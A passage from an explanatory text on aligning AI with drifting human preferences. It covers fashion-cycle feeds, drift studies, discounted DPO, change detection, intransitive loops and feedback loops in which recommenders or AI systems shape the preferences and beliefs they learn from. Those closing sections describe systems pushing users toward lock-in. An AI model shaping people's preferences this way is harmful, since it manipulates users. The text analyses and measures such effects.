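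An advertisement that correctly says a coat is warm raises few problems under any of these accounts, because it corrects a belief and leaves the decision to the customer. One that shows the coat on a group of laughing friends contains no factual error, so the fourth condition doesn't rule it out. Its effect on one customer is also too small to exceed any reasonable limit on influence. But a thousand such advertisements from a hundred companies could change what she wants, even if each company stayed within its limit. A regulator could set a combined limit, but would then have to divide it among the companies.

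A fashion-driven feed is harder still to judge. The ranking change that started a fashion cycle by showing Conformists and Nonconformists more of each other deceived nobody, and everyone's basic wish to match or to differ stayed the same. If a researcher asks Nora at the end of the period whether she is happy with her blue coat, her answer depends on whether the period ended in a blue or red phase. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could ask for endorsement over a stretch of time instead. For fashion, that stretch should cover at least one full cycle, and the researcher should ask Nora about the feed rather than the coat.

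The limit on influence also gives odd results when tastes are cyclical. Suppose a feed brings a fashion forward by half a cycle and changes nothing else. Nora now wants red whenever she would have wanted blue, so the measured gap is always at its maximum, and the total grows for as long as it is measured. Yet she still spends as much time in each phase as before. A developer could instead compare how often her tastes reverse, or how much of the time she wears something she no longer likes. By those measures, shifting a cycle's timing would be harmless, but replacing a settled custom with a cycle would be harmful.

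### The value judgement returns

One objection to judging only how preferences change is that it doesn't let developers avoid ranking people's ends. Someone still has to decide that a human tutor is the right comparison, that Charlie's habits are unhealthy, and how much regret is too much. Kanwal and Tran admit that once a model includes changing preferences, alignment is underdetermined until someone adds a view about which changes are improvements. The cases of Bob and Diana, whose ratings are identical, illustrate the same point.

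One reply is that people with very different goals can agree about methods. A vegan and a butcher will disagree about Alice's burger, but both can object to an assistant that lies to her about it. This is a good reply for deception and coercion, but it is weaker for the advertisement with the laughing friends, because people disagree about that method too.

Kanwal and Tran defend their framework partly by arguing that it makes the judgements explicit. A company that trains on clicks also takes a position on which changes are acceptable, but an unwritten one. If a developer publishes a baseline and a limit, outsiders can dispute the numbers. Carroll and colleagues add that when friends' wishes change, people still help them in mostly acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it. They think AI systems may be able to do the same, much as societies hold elections although no voting method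 is perfect. That seems reasonable for everyday help, but a feed influences millions of people, whereas a friend influences only a few and sees most of the consequences.

Developers could also let the person concerned judge how their preferences change. Carroll and colleagues note that people in their model can't directly rate a move from one state of mind to another, and suggest that allowing this might capture what makes influence legitimate. Diana could then ask for nudges when she is tired, and Bob could refuse conversion. This would give the system a reason to treat them differently. But these wishes can also change. Once Diana is on the couch, she may withdraw her permission, as Alice did.

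A delay might settle some of these disputes. Alice could tell her assistant that any change to its instructions takes effect after 24 hours. A craving that lasts an evening would pass before the change took effect, but if Alice had recovered or really changed her mind, she would lose only a day. This works because her considered changes of mind last much longer than her cravings. Nora's phases last more than two years, so a delay would help her only if she were willing to wait that long for a coat. A delay wouldn't help the nobleman's wife either, because her husband will still want his land back next year, and she will still have to decide whether she made her promise to him or to his younger self.

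## Learning preferences that drift

A learning system usually has to infer what a person wants from choices, ratings and passing remarks, whereas the nobleman told his wife what he wanted at 25 and at 50. By the time the system has collected enough evidence, the preference may have changed. This change is called preference drift, and it is hard to tell apart from ordinary inconsistency.

### Asking the same question twice

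In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how much people's moral choices vary over a few days. They asked participants to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient's description listed eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. Participants made 60 of these choices per session, in up to five sessions about two days apart. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions.

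Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers least when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and more often when the features were more evenly split. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, had also found that people changed their answers more often when the cases were harder.

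The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the person's two models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

People's choices were harder to predict when their preferences were unstable. Keswani and colleagues compared the 147 participants who were stable on both measures with the 153 who were unstable on both. Neural networks trained separately on each person's choices, using the Bradley-Terry model, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. They also trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's choices together. The gap for this model was 5 points, but it predicted every group less accurately than the individual networks did.

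Some of this error is unavoidable. If a woman randomly gives her less usual answer 20% of the time, a system that always predicts her usual answer will still be wrong 20% of the time. But random answers should keep the error high and steady, while drift should make it grow after training. In the unstable group, the error grew significantly in three of four tests, so these people were probably not just answering at random.

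That still doesn't show that their moral views changed. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out which features mattered most to them, or they may have tired of reading eight features for each patient. An AI system should probably follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but both could produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

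It would help a little to compare how often people contradict themselves when a question is repeated within a session and across sessions. Suppose they do so 15% of the time within a session and 20% of the time a week apart. If the extra contradictions come from lasting changes, people have changed their underlying answer in about 7% of cases. But this calculation doesn't show whether they reconsidered or got bored.

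The study covers only days, and most participants had probably never thought about who should get a kidney. Their preferences about coffee might be much steadier between sessions. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, a 2026 paper, gives another reason to ask people more than once. A rating given during a conversation can mislead when the consequences of the advice appear only later.

### Retraining, windows and discounts

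The simplest way to deal with drift is to retrain the system on newer data. Suppose a company retrains its model every January on the previous year's comparisons. The average comparison is six months old when the model comes out and 18 months old by the end of the year. If the company retrained every month on the latest 12 months of data, the average age would stay between six and seven months.

Newer preferences shouldn't always replace older ones, though. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, notes that an answer people newly prefer may violate an older safety rule. If users come to like a more casual tone, a developer can let the model adopt it while still requiring the model to refuse to help make bombs.

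A model that trains only on the latest 12 months of data uses a sliding window. It counts a comparison from 11 months ago in full and one from 13 months ago not at all. Discounting gradually reduces the weight of each comparison as it ages.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, added a discount to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version, called non-stationary DPO, minimizes

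$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\ln\sigma(h_i), \qquad h_i = c\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i)} - \ln\frac{\pi(a_i')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i')}\right]$$

In comparison *i*, made at time $t_i$, a person preferred answer $a_i$ to answer $a_i'$. The model being trained assigns probability π to an answer, and the model it started from assigns $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity $h_i$ measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, scaled by a constant *c*. The function σ turns $h_i$ into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The only difference from ordinary DPO is the factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives older comparisons less weight. If γ is 0.95, a comparison 20 steps older than the newest one counts for 36% as much, and one 50 steps older counts for 8% as much.

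Son and colleagues tested the method on simulated drift over 100 time steps:

- In a small artificial problem, preferences stayed fixed for a third of the time, changed gradually, and then stayed fixed again. Discounting and sliding windows both coped well and ordinary DPO didn't. Discounting needed fewer training steps than the windows did.
- In a test with survey questions, opinions moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Discounting predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for the ordinary methods. Simply adding the date to each question hardly helped.
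- In tests where preferences changed suddenly, discounting was up to 20 points more accurate. The gap was largest when most preferences had reversed shortly before the end.

When there was no drift, discounting did as well as ordinary DPO. Son and colleagues also proved a limit on the error of a simplified version of discounting. The limit shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where *n* is the number of comparisons, while comparable limits for fixed preferences shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as much data under drift, compared with four times as much when preferences are fixed.

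These are good results for one-way changes. The old preferences never came back in any test, so old data could only mislead. In one set of tests, the researchers also chose γ using a formula that included the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't normally know. However, the method was not very sensitive to γ in the artificial problem.

### Looking for the moment of change

A system can also keep all its data until it detects a change, and then start again. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) studies systems that repeatedly show a person two options and record which one she prefers. One of its methods keeps a window of recent results for each pair of options and compares the two halves of the window to detect a change.

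Suppose a music service's window holds 100 comparisons of jazz with folk. Jazz wins 35 of the first 50 and 20 of the last 50, a difference of 15. If the listener had liked both equally throughout, a difference that large would occur in about one window in 300, so the service might reasonably conclude that her taste has changed. But a service that compares 100 songs has 4,950 pairs to watch, and would get about 17 false alarms from one window per pair. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

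The service also has to keep offering comparisons whose results seem settled. If it stops playing folk to someone who used to dislike folk, it can't detect that she now likes it.

Detection works best for abrupt changes, such as when a second person starts using the account. Kolpaczki and colleagues note that taste in music can also shift with the time of year. A gradual change like that has no single date. If the service restarts its learning anyway, it discards what it learned last winter just before winter returns.

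### Assistants that remember

An assistant that talks to someone for months can learn her preferences from more than comparisons. If she mentions a new job or a new baby, it might infer that her preferences have changed. This requires an explicit model of preference dynamics, which describes how a person's preferences change from one state to the next and what causes the changes.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected data for such a model from 160 people over 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they were planning and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences that went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these shifts may have been ordinary inconsistency, as in the kidney study. The data also include plans that fell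 through, so researchers could check how often ratings move that far without the experience. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they may not be typical.

Li and colleagues then used AI models to write six-month conversation histories for 360 imaginary users. In these histories, a life event can change a user's preference without the user saying so. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct advice. The model being tested must choose from five replies the one that best suits her now. One of the five suits her old preference.

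The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. All 25 did worse on preferences that had changed, but only by 2.7 points on average, so most of the difficulty wasn't due to drift. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated option 29% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options.

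Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, did no better on a sample of 200 questions when the researchers gave them only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points. They apparently had the evidence but failed to infer the change from it. Showing models only the most recent messages reduced accuracy, with Opus 4.5 falling from 52% to 43% on changed preferences. A short sliding window can leave out the conversation that explains the change.

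However, the "correct" conclusion depends on how the researchers wrote the stories. Human annotators usually agreed with it, but a real chief executive might enjoy Socratic discussion more than ever. Most of the experiences in the human data weren't followed by large changes, although many were probably smaller events than a new career. An assistant that inferred a new personality from every life event would often be wrong. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a useful check for this error, in which about a tenth of the simulated users never change their preferences. *AlpsBench* (2026), which draws on real conversations, also reports that current models have trouble with preference drift.

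*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that forgets different kinds of preference at different speeds. Its confidence in a lasting value halves in about 69 days unless something confirms it, compared with a week for a preference tied to one setting and a day and a half for a passing goal. When it is too unsure what to do with a new remark, it asks the user.

In tests on simulated conversations, a simpler assistant that favoured recent remarks adapted fastest, but it treated 41% of sarcastic comments, typos and other weak evidence as real changes in preference. CAPTURE did this with 9% of them and was only slightly slower to adapt. It followed 83.5% of genuine changes, compared with 85.7% for the simpler assistant. CAPTURE did better on preferences that came and went, because it could store an old preference while using a new one.

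### What a cycle does to the estimate

Suppose the strength of Nora's preference for blue over red, *s*, rises and falls smoothly: *s*(*t*) = sin(ω*t*). Here ω is 2π divided by the length of a full cycle, which takes 54 months in the fashion game's worked example. A system estimates her preference with exponential memory, so each past observation loses weight at a steady rate as it ages. If τ is the average age of the data it uses, weighted in this way, its estimate *e* moves towards *s* according to

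$$\tau\frac{de}{dt} = s - e$$

The estimate settles into a cycle of the same length, but smaller and later: *e* = *G* sin(ω*t* − φ). Substituting this into the equation gives

$$G\big[\sin(\omega t-\varphi) + \omega\tau\cos(\omega t-\varphi)\big] = \sin(\omega t)$$

The expression in brackets is a sine wave of height $\sqrt{1+\omega^2\tau^2}$ that runs ahead of sin(ω*t* − φ) by an angle of arctan(ωτ). For the two sides to match,

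$$G = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2\tau^2}}, \qquad \text{lag} = \frac{\varphi}{\omega} = \frac{\arctan(\omega\tau)}{\omega}$$

When ωτ is 1, the estimate keeps 71% of the real swing and runs an eighth of a cycle late. For Nora, that happens with a memory of 8.6 months:

| Memory τ | Share of the swing kept | Lag | Time spent ranking the wrong colour first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 94% | 2.9 months | 11% |
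| 8.6 months | 71% | 6.8 months | 25% |
| 2 years | 34% | 10.5 months | 39% |
| 5 years | 14% | 12.3 months | 45% |

When the system's memory is very long, its estimate lags Nora's preference by nearly a quarter of a cycle, so it ranks the wrong colour first almost half the time. The estimate also swings so little that Nora looks nearly indifferent between the colours.

A sliding window can do worse. A window of length *w* has a lag of *w*/2 and multiplies the swing by

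$$\frac{\sin(\omega w/2)}{\omega w/2}$$

If the window covers exactly one cycle, this factor is zero and the system reports that Nora is indifferent, however strongly she feels at any moment. If the window covers 90% of a cycle, the estimate keeps 11% of the swing but lags by 45% of a cycle, so the system picks the wrong colour 90% of the time. A developer who chose four years of data to be thorough would get similarly poor results for Nora.

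A shorter memory reduces the lag, but leaves the system with fewer observations to average. Suppose the chance that Nora picks blue swings between 30% and 70%, and she makes *n* comparisons a month. If *A* is the size of the swing on either side of 50% and σ² is the variance of a single answer, the average squared error is

$$\frac{A^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\omega^2\tau^2}{1+\omega^2\tau^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2n\tau}$$

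The first term, which comes from the lag and the reduced swing, grows with τ, while the second, which comes from noise, shrinks. With four comparisons a month, the best memory is about four and a half months, and the typical error is 10 percentage points. A memory of one month gives an error of 17 points, which is worse than the 14 points from always guessing 50%. With 40 comparisons a month, the best memory falls to about two months and the error to 5 points.

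Pooling people's data gives the system more to learn from, but it helps only if their tastes move together. In the fashion game, the tastes of Conformists and Nonconformists peak at different times, so combining their data hides much of the swing in each group's tastes.

A developer who knows that tastes are cyclical can use old data better. If Nora's tastes repeat every 54 months, her choices from 54 months ago are a better guide to what she wants now than her choices from 27 months ago, but discounting older data gives the 27-month-old choices more weight. The developer could instead fit a curve that repeats every 54 months, which has no lag and uses all the data. But if the assumed cycle is 10% too long, the curve will be half a cycle out after about five cycles and will predict the opposite of what she wants. Real fashions are rarely regular enough for this method, so it might be better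 to model the cause and record what the people around Nora are wearing. The system could then detect a change in her preference at once, provided it knows that she is a Conformist and her friends don't object to being recorded.

Smoothing away a cycle can be the right choice. If Alice craves fast food every evening, a system with a month's memory keeps only about half a percent of the daily swing in her preferences, which would suit her if she regards the cravings as interruptions. But a system with the same memory would track Nora's fashion cycle fairly closely. A developer who picks one memory length for everyone therefore also decides which preference changes the system can detect.

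### A loop that Nora never held

With two colours, pooling data from different dates can make Nora look indifferent. With three, it can make her look irrational. Suppose she also considers green, and spends equal time in three phases:

| Phase | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | Blue, red, green |
| 2 | Red, green, blue |
| 3 | Green, blue, red |

If the developers collect 300 comparisons of each pair, spread evenly over the phases, blue beats red, red beats green, and green beats blue, each by 200 to 100. The totals form a loop like the stamp collector's, even though Nora's ranking was consistent every day. The arithmetic is the same as when three voters' majority preferences form a cycle, with Nora in each phase taking the place of one voter.

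The Bradley-Terry model gives all three colours the same score. Its best-fitting scores make each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and each colour wins 300 of its 600 comparisons. So the model predicts an even split for every pair, though one colour in each pair wins two thirds of the time.

A developer could check whether the loop is real by asking Nora about all three pairs on the same day, and repeating this on many days. Someone who answered at random would produce a loop on a quarter of those days. If Nora almost never does, the loop comes from combining answers she gave on different dates, and the developer can fix it by keeping the date with each answer.

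Some preferences may really be intransitive, and some methods don't force them onto a single scale. Son and colleagues mention several based on game theory. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed one of these, Nash learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Developers then treat answering as a contest between two systems and look for a strategy that no other strategy beats more than half the time.

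This method returns the option that beats every other, if there is one. When preferences form a loop, it returns a mixture, which for Nora's pooled data means recommending each colour a third of the time. In a less even loop, the result can differ sharply from Bradley-Terry. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Bradley-Terry gives A the highest score because of its large win over B, so a system that maximizes the score always chooses A, even though people prefer C to A. The game-based method chooses C two thirds of the time, and A and B a sixth of the time each. No option or mixture of options beats that strategy on average.

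A mixture is reasonable when preferences really form a loop, but it suits Nora poorly. It would give her the colour she currently likes best only a third of the time, whereas a system that kept track of dates could almost always do so.

Real loops that also change over time are harder still to learn. Ideally, a learner would react only to changes in the best option that are large enough to matter. According to *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024), *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) showed that this is impossible in general without strong transitivity assumptions or some advance knowledge of the changes. The 2024 paper gets improved results under a weaker condition, which requires the best option to beat each rival by at least as much as any other option does but allows the rest to form loops.

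### Training on preferences the system has shaped

So far, each new comparison has been evidence about a person whose preferences change independently of the system. If the system also influences those preferences, the comparison is partly evidence about the system.

Suppose 55% of people would prefer blue coats to red without a recommender, a lead of 5 points over an even split. The recommender shows more of whichever colour its latest data favour. Each point of measured lead adds 0.8 points to the next round's lead, on top of the original 5:

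$$L_{k+1} = 5 + 0.8\,L_k$$

The lead grows from 5 to 9 to 12.2 points and eventually settles at 25, when 75% of people prefer blue. If the company retrains the system every round, the predictions become more accurate as the lead levels off, and the company may conclude that it has learned what its users want. But the recommender produced 20 of the 25 points. If each point of lead added a full point or more to the next round's lead, the lead would keep growing until nearly everyone preferred blue.

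Discounting old data makes this problem harder to see, because the method discards the oldest comparisons first as out of date, and those are the ones the recommender has affected least.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a similar loop for beliefs. In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes their own measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these reports and tells everyone the result, which people treat as independent evidence even though it includes their own opinions. They then report back with more confidence than they should have. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI gives each person and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives the AI. The group becomes certain of a false answer if

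$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left side is the factor by which confidence grows each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and weights of 0.2, it is 4, so the recycled confidence soon outweighs any new measurements. With weights of 0.05, it is 0.25, and the group eventually finds the truth. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, so a large *N* alone doesn't guarantee lock-in.

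They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions on a political or social question and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that had read all their opinions. On all four topics tested, the group converged near one end of the range of views. This shows that the mechanism can work with opinions in ordinary language. However, the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority, and real people also learn from friends, newspapers and experience.

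The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT, and measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were. For concepts about morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, though other measures were less consistent. When they followed the most active users individually, all six estimates pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

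The subjects people write about are an imperfect measure of what they prefer. Users might ask about fewer subjects because a new version of a chatbot is especially good at some of them. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and say that they don't yet know why variety fell. They recommend randomized experiments, which companies could run on their own chatbots and outside researchers could run with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's replies.

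In one such experiment, a randomized holdout, a company withholds the recommender from a random group of users. If 75% of people with the recommender prefer blue coats and 55% of the holdout group do, the company can attribute the 20-point difference to the recommender. It should measure these preferences by offering both groups the same choice outside the platform, since people who are shown mostly blue coats may buy them only because they see few others.

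The holdout has several limits:

- It gives an average, so it can't show which users would have preferred red without the recommender.
- It underestimates the effect if people influence each other. If the holdout group picks up half of the effect from friends, 65% of them will prefer blue and the measured difference will be only 10 points.
- It can't remove influence from before the experiment.
- It can mislead if tastes are cyclical. If the recommender only brings a fashion forward by half a cycle, a short test may find that it makes people like blue more or less, depending on the phase, and the difference averages out to zero over a full cycle.

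The company could reduce the influence of friends by withholding the recommender from whole towns. But people in the same town resemble each other, so each additional person adds less information. With a thousand towns of a thousand users each, and a correlation of 0.05 between people in the same town, the million users provide about as much information as 20,000 unrelated ones.

The company could also train the recommender only on comparisons from the holdout group, which would break much of the loop. If the group is 5% of users, the random error would be about four and a half times as large as with data from all users. The recommender would learn that 55% of people prefer blue, although 75% of its users now do. A fifth of its users would get recommendations for a taste they no longer have.
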